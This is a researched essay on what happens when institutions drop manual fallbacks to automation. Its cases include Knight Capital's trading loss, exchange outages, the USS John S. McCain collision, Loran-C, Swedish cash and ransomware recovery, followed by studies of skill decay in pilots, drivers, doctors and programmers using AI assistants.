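Knight's staff tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market. The system made four million trades in 154 stocks in the 45 minutes before staff stopped the orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. It needed a rescue from investors within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

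Only 212 customer orders set this off, fewer than five a minute, and a few clerks with telephones could have handled them. The clerks couldn't have replaced the whole system, which normally carried at least 1 per cent of US share trading, but Knight only needed someone to turn it off, because customers could send their orders to other brokers.

An automatic limit would have worked better than a person. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any system that could block orders. The account's positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. Senior staff instead had to watch a screen that lagged in heavy trading and didn't show the limits.

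### CME's screens fail, with pits and without

CME has had serious electronic failures both before and after it closed its futures pits, so the two periods can be compared. On 8 April 2014, electronic trading stopped in 31 agricultural markets. *Faulty technology triggered CME trading outage* (Damouni and Polansek, 2014) reports that the failure was set off by a trading halt in a single market, a safety measure meant to stop only that market.

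The pits were still open when CME Group's electronic trading went down, a little over half an hour before grain trading closed for the day. Screens had been carrying nearly 95 per cent of the grain trade, according to Reuters' *CME Group trading outage exposes weakened trading floor* (2014), so floor traders suddenly had to handle far more business than usual. Brokers couldn't keep up, and some orders went unfilled.

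The official closing price of corn for December delivery was $5.13 a bushel, although nobody had paid more than $5.10 that day. CME had calculated it from a few unusual trades in the pit. A contract covers 5,000 bushels, so each one was overvalued by at least $150, including those held by people who had no way to trade that afternoon.

Even so, the floor traders did better than their numbers suggested. A later Reuters analysis, reported in *CME vows to keep trading pits open if electronic platform fails*, found that they had largely replaced screen trading in some markets. The National Grain and Feed Association wanted CME to close the pits too if the screens failed again, so that everyone would have the same access. Terry Duffy, CME's chairman, refused, saying that most traders could reach the pits. The evidence from that afternoon suggests he was right to keep them open, but he should have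 stopped using a handful of pit trades to set a price for everyone else. CME closed most of its futures pits 15 months later.

On the night of 27 November 2025, the cooling failed at a data centre near Chicago and CME's markets stopped. CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to switch to it because it expected a short interruption, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The outage lasted ten hours.

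CME's markets had been averaging more than 26 million contracts a day, and Advisor Perspectives' *Frustration, Confusion Ripple Across Markets on CME Outage* (2025) puts daily trading in just two of its stock-index futures at about $1 trillion. This time traders had no futures pits where they could go back to trading by hand. Some bought and sold the underlying government bonds instead, at worse prices. Currency dealers' spreads widened to between two and four times their normal width, according to *CME outage sparks FX soul search*.

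The outage happened on the night of the Thanksgiving holiday, which limited the damage. CME's choice to wait is understandable, because switching sites is disruptive and waiting always seems better when staff expect a repair within the hour. But an hour later, they may expect the same thing again. A rule fixed in advance, such as switching after 60 minutes whatever the engineers predict, would have avoided this.

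The Tokyo Stock Exchange lost a whole day of trading on 1 October 2020. At 7:04 a.m. a memory fault disabled a storage device, and the system failed to switch automatically to a second one. The exchange had closed its trading floor in 1999, so here too nobody could trade on it by hand. Engineers could have restarted the system, but the Tokyo Stock Exchange (2020) admitted that it had no rule for resuming trading after such a halt, and brokers had already sent orders that a restart would have wiped out. The exchange later developed restart procedures.

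The Tokyo Stock Exchange reopened the morning after its outage and prices held steady, according to The Financial Express' *Tokyo Stock Exchange resumes trading a day after outage, market steady*. Stock markets close every night and weekend anyway, so they can probably stay shut for at least a day without serious harm. The NYSE stayed shut for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A closure is harder on futures traders, because an airline or a bank may be relying on a contract to limit its losses while prices elsewhere keep moving.

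### What replaced people as the safeguard

Regulators and exchanges responded to these and earlier failures with rules for stopping trades:

| Safeguard | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day | Trading halts for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20 per cent |
| US single-stock pause | Price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock halts for at least five minutes |
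| US pre-trade limit | A broker's order looks mistaken or exceeds a credit or capital limit | The broker's system blocks the order |
| EU kill function | A trading firm or exchange decides to use it | The system cancels a firm's outstanding orders at once |

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020) describes corresponding limits on some stock-index futures, which are meant to stop people from moving their selling from one market to the other. Single-stock pauses followed the 2010 crash. Since 2018, EU rules have required exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

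The market-wide circuit breaker halted US trading four times in March 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report* (2021), which the exchanges prepared at the SEC's request, found that the breaker had worked as intended. The exchanges were judging their own device, but trading did resume after 15 minutes each time.

Pauses can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many different shares. Dealers price such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, and they struggled to do so while some of those shares weren't trading. Many of the funds briefly sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

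Pre-trade limits depend on brokers setting them up properly. The US rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when its system failed. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate, which mistakenly confirmed only that the company had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that Knight had never considered in its reviews whether its order system might malfunction.

These safeguards can stop a market but cannot run one. Other rules cover restarting trading after a failure. EU exchanges have had to plan to resume within about two hours, and US stock exchanges by the next business day. They do this with a second set of computers.

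### Why exchanges can't go back to trading by hand

In 2000 the two big Chicago exchanges that later became part of CME Group traded about 460 million contracts, or about 1.8 million each working day, mostly in pits with thousands of people in them. CME averaged 26 million a day in October 2025, about 14 times as many, partly because it had since bought exchanges in New York.

A manual fallback wouldn't need to handle all of today's volume. Much of it exists only because trading is so cheap, and fast firms could stop trading contracts with one another for a day without hurting anyone. But if even one contract in ten were essential, people would have to trade 2.6 million a day, about 40 per cent more than the pits handled in 2000. CME would need a larger floor than Chicago ever had, with a full staff on standby for a failure that might happen once in several years.

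Speed is a harder problem than volume because adding more skilled people doesn't solve it. Suppose a pit trader offers to sell oil at $70 a barrel, and news then pushes the price on an electronic exchange to $70.20. Anyone with a computer can buy from the pit trader at $70 and sell on the exchange at a profit before the trader can change the offer. Kirilenko and colleagues found a pattern in E-mini trades consistent with fast programs doing this to slower ones. A human trader could avoid these losses only by quoting a spread so wide that few customers would accept it.

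Trading by hand therefore works well only if every connected market slows down too. When the NYSE closed for four months at the start of the First World War, brokers traded shares in the street outside. They could do so because the world's other main exchanges had also closed, and nobody could get prices faster.

Automation has also saved investors a lot of money, and it has saved banks money too. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld showed in 2011 that spreads narrowed, mainly for large companies, when NYSE introduced automatic price quotes in stages in 2003. People in share sales, trading and research at the largest investment banks earn an average of $500,000, according to MIT Technology Review, so 600 traders on that pay would cost $300 million a year.

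If automation saves investors half a cent a share in a market that trades ten billion shares a day, it saves them $12.6 billion over a year of 252 trading days. If the exchange also lost one full day every five years because it had no manual fallback, that day would have to do $63 billion of harm to cancel out the saving, far more than Tokyo's lost day did.

An exchange can keep the savings from closing its trading floor and still protect itself against failure. US shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, so investors could keep trading when NYSE stopped in 2015. Nearly all trading in a given futures contract happens on one exchange, so futures traders depend on that exchange's backup site. Unlike a trading floor, a second data centre can handle the full volume at full speed, and CME's would have been enough in November 2025 if CME had used it. But if both sites run the same software,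 a bug like Knight's could stop them both.

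## Who has rebuilt a fallback after dropping it, and what did that take?

The US Navy, several governments and Sweden's central bank have tried to restore fallbacks that they had dropped or neglected, while exchanges have had little reason to bring back manual trading. An institution can spend years deciding to restore a fallback and then only months building it, so the decision and the rebuilding need separate dates.

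### Physical throttles on US destroyers

In the early 2000s the US Navy wanted to sail its destroyers with fewer people. It chose a system built by Northrop Grumman, according to Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the results for the newsroom ProPublica. A traditional bridge could hold a dozen or more sailors, and the new one needed as few as three. Sailors kept a steering wheel but lost the throttles, the levers that set the speed of the propellers, and had to set the speed on a touchscreen instead.

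The destroyer USS John S. McCain received the system in 2016. On 21 August 2017 it was nearing Singapore in heavy traffic when the captain saw the young helmsman struggling to handle steering and speed together. He told a sailor at the next console to take over the speed. Someone also transferred the steering, and nobody noticed. The helmsman turned his wheel, saw no effect and reported that he had lost steering.

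In the confusion, the crew moved control of the two propeller shafts to the second console one shaft at a time, which unlinked them. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, only the left propeller slowed, and the ship swung left. It collided with an oil tanker three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's report, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. With a pair of levers, the sailor controlling the speed could have seen and felt that one was further forward than the other. According to an official report on the collision quoted by Task & Purpose, throttles give operators "immediate and tactile feedback".

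The McCain's crew was already using a fallback when this happened. Its captain distrusted the new steering system, which raised dozens of alarms that month, so he had switched it to a backup manual mode. Sailors at both consoles normally had to confirm a transfer of steering, but backup mode let one console take control alone so that sailors elsewhere could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, a summary from the US accident investigator, lists the backup mode as a contributing factor but mainly blames the Navy's poor oversight and training.

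Many sailors also thought the emergency button sent control to the rear of the ship, when it actually pulled control to wherever someone pressed it. People at both ends pressed it, and control of the steering moved three times in 16 seconds. The man responsible for training the crew had received at most an hour of instruction. The ship had plenty of ways to override its steering, but the crew lacked the skill and information to use them.

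After the collision, Navy engineers surveyed the fleet and found that sailors overwhelmingly preferred physical controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported the decision to bring throttles back. An admiral said the new kit would be "relatively easy to install", but engineers still had to develop and test new software, and the first ship, USS Ramage, needed time in a shipyard. The U.S. Navy's *USS Ramage Holds Change of Command Ceremony* (2021) reported that the ship's crew first used the throttles in sea trials at the end of a 13-month maintenance period. That was about two years after the decision and nearly four after the collision.

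The rest of the fleet took longer. In late 2019 the Navy planned to refit 32 destroyers over seven years. It had installed the original touchscreens at a similar pace, because the work took months and had to wait until each ship was due for long maintenance. Sullivan (2023), in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*, describes sailors from USS Fitzgerald practising in a Philadelphia laboratory in May 2023 on equipment that their own ship would not have until the following year. The Fitzgerald had been in a separate fatal collision two months before the McCain's.

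The cost of the throttles alone is unclear because the $27.4 million contract change described in AFCEA's *Northrop Grumman is Supplying Naval DDG-51 Bridge and Navigation Systems* bought throttle kits together with complete bridge systems and engineering work. The throttles supplement the touchscreens instead of replacing them, and make it easier for a sailor to set the right speed. They needed new software, so they probably still send their commands through the ship's computers, in which case they wouldn't help if the computers failed.

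### Navigating by the stars

A navigator with a sextant measures the angle between the horizon and a star, notes the exact time, and uses printed tables to work out a line on the chart that the ship must be on. A second star gives another line, and the ship is where they cross. A Naval Academy instructor said a skilled person can get within about a mile and a half (*In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). The Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of US satellites, is accurate to within feet, but a ship can't use it if the ship's receivers fail or an enemy jams the signal.

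The US Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation in 1998, and the Navy ended the training throughout the fleet in 2006. The Navy restored the subject for ships' navigators in 2011. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Academy resumed teaching it in the summer of 2015, on the instructions of the Navy's most senior officer. Officers cited cyberattacks as a reason, along with ordinary electrical and satellite failures.

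The revival was easy to organise because much of what it needed had survived. The Academy still had its sextants, although museums and yacht owners had asked for them in 1998. The US Merchant Marine Academy in New York had never stopped teaching the course, and one of its teachers shared his materials with Annapolis. But a foundation that a former Navy captain had started in the early 1980s to keep the skill alive had closed in 2002. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak, and he said it closed because the old navigators had died.

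The Academy restored much less than it had dropped. Its students received three hours of theory within a broader course. A spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that they did not learn to use the sextant, so the course did not prepare them to find a ship's position with one. The Navy's school for surface warfare officers taught 26 hours, including sextant practice. Those hours probably did more for the fleet than the Academy's three, because a ship needs only a few people who can use a sextant.

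In October 2015 the Navy was also writing a celestial navigation course for enlisted sailors, which it expected to start the next year. The Navy took five years to decide to teach its ships' navigators the subject again and nine to bring it back to the Academy, but building a course took only about a year.

### Loran-C and its unfinished successor

Loran-C was a network of powerful radio stations on land that ships and aircraft used to find their position. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If two stations send pulses at the same instant and a ship receives the one from station A 100 microseconds before the one from station B, the ship is 30 kilometres closer to A. That puts it somewhere on a known curve. Comparing A with a third station gives another curve, and the ship is where the two cross. Loran signals are far stronger and much harder to block than satellite navigation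 signals, which are so faint when they reach the ground that a cheap jammer can drown them out.

The US Coast Guard ran Loran-C for 52 years, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Let Coast Guard Operate eLORAN*. By 2009 most navigators had switched to GPS, and the Obama administration expected to save about $190 million over five years by closing the network. Engineers had already begun upgrading it to a more precise version called eLoran. gCaptain's *Last chance for a fight… eLoran* (2009) reported that an independent team assessing the upgrade for the government had unanimously recommended finishing it and keeping eLoran as the national backup to GPS for 20 years. An earlier evaluation, quoted in the FAA's *The Global Loran / eLoran Infrastructure Evolution* (2014), had found that modernised Loran could support some aircraft landings, ships entering harbour and precise timekeeping during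 a GPS failure.

Congress allowed the closure of Loran-C provided that the Coast Guard certified it would not harm safety at sea and the Department of Homeland Security certified that the country did not need the network as a backup to GPS. Both did so, and the Coast Guard began shutting down the signal on 8 February 2010, as planned in its *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010). According to Maritime Professional's *CG to Terminate t Loran-C*, the Coast Guard argued that nobody had designed Loran-C as a backup for GPS. That was true, since Loran-C came first, but it had no bearing on whether the network could back up GPS.

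Eight months after the Loran shutdown began, Congress ordered a study of whether the country needed a backup to GPS. The government's history, *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, also lists later attempts to reverse course. A 2014 law temporarily stopped the Coast Guard from dismantling the remaining sites. In 2018 Congress told the transport secretary to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing, which phone networks, banks and power companies use to synchronise their equipment. The requirement applied only if Congress provided the money. In February 2024 the transport department announced that neither it nor the defence department wanted the old Loran sites, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Enhanced Long-Range Navigation (eLORAN)*. More than 16 years after the shutdown, the United States still has no national eLoran service.

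Closing Loran may still prove to have been a reasonable gamble. It saved about $38 million a year, and the country hasn't had a nationwide GPS failure since. A 2019 study for the US government estimated that such a failure would cost about $1 billion a day. If Loran had prevented all of that harm, keeping it would have paid for itself if GPS failed for one day every 26 years. But it would have prevented only part of the harm, and only for people who had bought receivers, so GPS would have to be down more often than that to justify the expense. The government also closed Loran against the unanimous advice of the team that had assessed the upgrade for it.

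#### Other countries' networks

In 2014 Britain started an eLoran service for ships near several of its eastern ports. The service relied partly on stations abroad, and it ended in 2015 when France and Norway closed theirs. Britain kept its transmitter at Anthorn in Cumbria, but a single station can supply only the time, because a ship needs at least three to find its position.

The British government now wants a network of its own. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025) set out a plan for a first service by early 2028 and a full one by 2030, with contracts starting in April 2027. Even if builders meet those dates, Britain will have been without the full service for about 14 years. The department was still asking companies what they could build and for how much, so the plan was not a firm commitment.

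Receivers are another obstacle, because manufacturers won't invest in them without a signal, and a government finds it hard to justify providing one before anyone can receive it. The American assessment team predicted in 2009 that users would need a government commitment before they bought equipment. In Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Timing Receivers* (2026), the government announced that it would pay £200,000 for working prototypes from the only company developing suitable receivers. A military buyer can avoid the problem by ordering transmitters and receivers together. UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming proof navigation tech* announced a two-year, £6 million contract to develop a deployable version.

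Other efforts are at earlier stages. *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), describes a proposal in Canada and three projects at the European Space Agency. The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS, so its enthusiasm doesn't show whether anyone will pay for them.

China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea never closed their Loran networks, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). South Korea's fallback is already useful because North Korea often jams GPS near the border. RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026) cites a South Korean politician's count of 78 days of jamming in 2024 and 248 in 2025. Kim's *South Korea to install 3 navigation stations* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the country's oceans ministry said it planned to add three stations to the existing three. The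 ministry has not announced sites, a budget or a schedule, so the expansion may be slow, but ships with a receiver can use the existing stations in the meantime.

### Cash in Sweden

Swedes largely stopped using cash without anyone deciding to abolish it. They switched to cards and, from 2012, to Swish, a phone payment service that the banks had set up together. In 2010 about four in ten people told the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, that they had used cash for their latest purchase in a shop. By 2022 fewer than one in ten said so. Roughly half of the country's bank branches stopped handling cash, and shops could legally refuse it by putting up a sign.

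Pensioners' groups and people in rural areas objected first, because some of them could no longer pay for things or deposit a shop's takings. Sweden's parliament responded with a law that has applied since 2021. The largest banks must let businesses deposit cash and must provide enough withdrawal points that no more than 0.3 per cent of the population, or about 30,000 people, lives over 25 kilometres from one.

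Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave Sweden another reason to keep cash, because an enemy could disable card payments by attacking the power supply or data networks. A new law in 2023 gave the Riksbank more responsibility for making sure people can pay during a crisis or war. In November 2024 the civil defence agency sent every household a booklet that advised keeping at least a week's worth of cash at home.

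These measures help people get cash, but people also need somewhere to spend it. In July 2021 a ransomware attack on a software supplier disabled the tills at Coop, a large Swedish supermarket chain, and hundreds of its shops closed. Even customers with cash couldn't buy anything there, because the shops had no working way to record a sale. A government inquiry proposed in 2024 that businesses selling essentials such as food and medicine should have to accept cash. That would help if card payments failed, but in an attack like the one on Coop, staff would also need a price list, a cash box and permission to sell without the till.

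The Riksbank has also worked on a fallback that doesn't involve cash. It set a target of July 2026 for shops selling essentials to accept cards offline. The terminal would store each payment and send it to the bank later. If the customer's account turned out to be empty, the shop or the bank would lose the money, so the companies involved had to agree on who would bear that risk.

Sweden had more to build on than the countries that closed Loran. Cash machines and armoured vans were still operating, and nearly every adult knew how to use banknotes. But progress has taken years because no single organisation runs the cash system. The government had to impose duties on banks, and then consider imposing them on shops, whose owners would pay most of the cost for a benefit that everyone shares. The total cost isn't known, partly because the banks bear much of it.

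### Working by hand after a cyberattack

Utilities and manufacturers sometimes learn how well their manual fallback works when an attacker disables their other controls. On 23 December 2015, hackers took remote control of operators' computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Some operators watched as the hackers moved their cursors and opened circuit breakers at one substation after another. About 225,000 customers lost power.

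The attackers tried to prolong the blackout. They wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers from the control room. They also flooded one company's call centre so that customers couldn't report faults. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours.

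The crews succeeded because the breakers still had working hand controls and enough people knew how to use them. American investigators and security researchers who studied the attack warned that more heavily automated grids might recover more slowly. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working and staff were operating parts of the network manually. Manual operation therefore required enough people to work in shifts and rest for much longer than the blackout lasted.

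On 19 March 2019, ransomware encrypted files on thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups while its plants switched to working by hand. Staff used printed orders and paper instructions where they had them, and some retired employees came back to show their former colleagues how to run production without the computers.

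This worked better for some jobs than others. Hydro's smelters kept running almost normally, with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into custom shapes relies on detailed customer specifications, and its output fell to about half of normal in the first days before recovering to 70 to 80 per cent within about a week. One of its units, which makes parts for buildings, was almost at a standstill for that week. Hydro put the total loss at roughly $70 million, though an idle plant would have cost more.

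### What separates quick restorations from slow ones

Some people only had to switch to equipment they already had, while others had to design new equipment or persuade somebody to pay for it. The times in the table start at the failure or the decision to restore the fallback, where the date is known.

| Case | Time to a working fallback | Equipment | People | Documents | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
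| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Up to six hours | In place | Available | Unclear | Unclear |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Days to weeks, at reduced output | In place | Available, including some retired staff | Some on paper | None known |
| Celestial navigation | About a year for a new course | Sextants kept | Teachers at another academy | Textbooks and course materials | Navy requirement restored by 2015 |
| Destroyer throttles | Two years for the first ship, seven or more planned for the fleet | Removed | Sailors on ships with older bridges | Manuals often out of date | None known |
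| Swedish cash | More than five years, still incomplete | Partly in place | Nearly all adults | Hardly needed | On large banks since 2021 |
| US Loran-C | Not restored after 16 years | Disused, partly dismantled | Dispersed | Technical records | For timing since 2018, if funded |

The quick cases differed from the slow ones most clearly in having working equipment available. The Ukrainian crews and Hydro's workers had machines they could operate that day, and the Naval Academy had its sextants. The Navy had plenty of sailors who knew how to use a throttle, but shipyards had to install the throttles first. The return to paper ballots followed the same pattern, since Dutch towns needed only pencils, while most American counties had to buy scanners.

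The equipment has to be in working order, as Loran shows. Congress protected some of the old sites from demolition, but a disused transmitter is of little use as a fallback without a crew or receivers. A legal duty also did little without money. Sweden's law had more effect than the American one because it named the banks that had to act and set a distance that officials could measure.

People matter as much as equipment, but the table doesn't show this well because most of these institutions still had the people they needed or could borrow them. An electricity company with perfect hand controls but nobody to send to its substations could not have restored power. The two fastest cases, Ukraine's utilities and Hydro, also make rebuilding look easier than it is, because they had never fully given up their fallbacks. Their speed is evidence for keeping a fallback, but little evidence of how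 quickly anyone could rebuild one from nothing.

All of these cases became public because somebody tried to restore a fallback or had to use one, so they leave out organisations that wanted a fallback back but never tried to rebuild it. Suppose 100 organisations want an old fallback back, but 80 drop the idea after asking the price. If 15 of the other 20 succeed, the known attempts will show a success rate of 75 per cent, although only 15 per cent of the organisations that wanted a fallback got one. Some easy restorations also go unrecorded, such as an office that retrains two clerks in a week, so the average rebuild time could be shorter or longer than these cases suggest. A fairer sample would include every fallback that a group of institutions dropped in a given year, with a check 20 years later on which ones they missed and which they got back.

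## How quickly do people lose the ability to take over?

People can lose the ability to take over from a machine while its manual controls still work. Bainbridge (1983) explained how in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on factories and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People in this role get little practice at running the process themselves. They have to run it when something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, so they need more skill than an ordinary operator but have less because they rarely practice.

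Bainbridge described how a practised operator changes a setting in a few moves and the plant settles smoothly at the new level, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. A practised operator who then spends years watching screens may become a beginner again. When the readings swing, that person can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the controls.

After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for something that almost never happens, so the Google employees who napped in the company's test cars were behaving normally. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training, because operators get the least practice.

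Suppose a plant's automation fails 60 times a year. Its six operators each handle ten failures and mishandle 1 per cent of them, causing 0.6 accidents a year. Engineers then cut the failures to six a year, so each operator takes over only once. If the operators now mishandle 10 per cent, the plant still has 0.6 accidents a year, and the more reliable automation hasn't made it any safer.

This effect has a limit, because people can at worst mishandle every failure, while engineers can keep making failures rarer. If the automation failed once in ten years, the plant would have at most one accident in that time, even if its operators couldn't take over at all. Bainbridge's argument therefore matters most when automation is good but still fails occasionally, or when even one accident in ten years would be too many.

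### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, in a Boeing 747 simulator. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised this at least sometimes. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

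They still handled the aircraft well. With the autopilot and its guidance display off, they strayed from the planned course on only one of 48 assignments while approaching the airport area. They missed assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the difference could have been chance.

They navigated much less well. Without the flight computer, they had to work out where they were, read the next step from a chart and set up the equipment for it. Four of the 16 failed to set the final course for landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made none of these errors. In another test, the experimenters made every airspeed reading false. Nearly all the pilots worked out what was wrong, but 15 came close enough to stalling to set off the warning, and eight set it off at least four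 times.

Casner and colleagues didn't compare these pilots with others who had kept practising, and hadn't tested them earlier in their careers, so some may never have been good at navigating by hand. An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, is better evidence of loss. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that they had trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying at all for four months, and then tested them. Their hand-eye skills had lasted well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position.

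In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results on skill decay and found a similar pattern outside aviation. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by an average of 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person was then doing worse than about 92 per cent of people fresh from training.

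Taking over relies heavily on the mental skills that fade without practice. Steering by hand for ten minutes on a clear day mostly exercises a pilot's manual skills, which would have lasted anyway.

### How long drivers need

People in partly automated cars still know how to drive, but they need time to find out what is happening around them. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took over in about 2.7 seconds on average. Many of those experiments put drivers in urgent situations. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 miles an hour without time pressure, response times ranged from about two seconds to nearly 26 seconds.

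At that speed a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and 800 metres in 26 seconds, so a warning timed for the average driver would come too late for many. Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Everyone in these experiments was awake and knew it was a test. A driver who had fallen asleep would need longer, and factory operators may need longer still. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A refresher course can't provide this knowledge because it depends on the current state of the process. Designers have to either give people enough warning or build a machine that can reach a safe state without them.

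### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark suspected growths on the screen and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the software was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without the software, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

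Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the drop, because each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and, as a group, they were still doing most of their earlier number without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. If they are right, the problem is one of attention, which may be easier to fix than a lost skill.

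The drop may also have had little to do with the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74 per cent more than in the first. Different patients or a faster pace could have lowered the detection rate. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

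The results from days with the software also suggest that another cause may have lowered detection on all days, whether or not doctors used it. With the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than before they had it, although trials of such software show an average gain of about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the trials exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened.

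The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the drop in adenoma detections. They had found adenomas in 37.5 per cent of patients beforehand, so part of the drop may be a return to their usual rate after an unusually good run.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a separate study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues reassuring. The Polish result is a good reason to run a trial that randomly assigns which doctors get the software and when, but it isn't yet good evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

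### Learning with an AI assistant

Unlike experienced doctors, people who use AI from the start may never acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of code for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two exercises, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished the exercises about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could have been chance.

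The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to correct an AI's work. The programmers without AI had more practice at this during the exercises. They ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them on their own.

Within the AI group, the four people who let the assistant write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But these groups are tiny, and the people who asked conceptual questions may have scored higher because they were more interested in learning.

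*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then three more without it. Those who had used the assistant got 57 per cent of the last three right, and the others got 74 per cent. The comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded people who did badly on the first 12 problems, and the assistant had helped some weak participants avoid exclusion. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand. Those who had used the assistant got 71 per cent right, and the others got 77 per cent.

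The people who worked without AI had probably benefited from practising on a dozen problems, and some of the AI users had probably become less willing to try. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the AI users can't have lost a skill they had before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that experiments like these don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

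People may not understand work they have delegated, even if they haven't lost any skills. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a simple web game. Some used an AI agent that edited the code, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The agent's users built better games but understood their own code much less well. Beginners who used the agent produced code as accurate as that of experts who used it, so a manager who saw only the finished game couldn't have told who was able to repair it. When the students had to extend their games without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the agent's users had better code to start from.

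Other experiments have found benefits that last after people stop using AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. Customer-support staff kept part of their improvement when their AI assistant was down.

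Results for lawyers are also mixed. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early on did better later without it. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the trial's tasks were more structured than many real legal assignments. Riva and colleagues report that in a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better on a later task without it, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google had a commercial interest in what seems to be the same experiment. The registered design, the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, mentions the company's goals for acquiring users.

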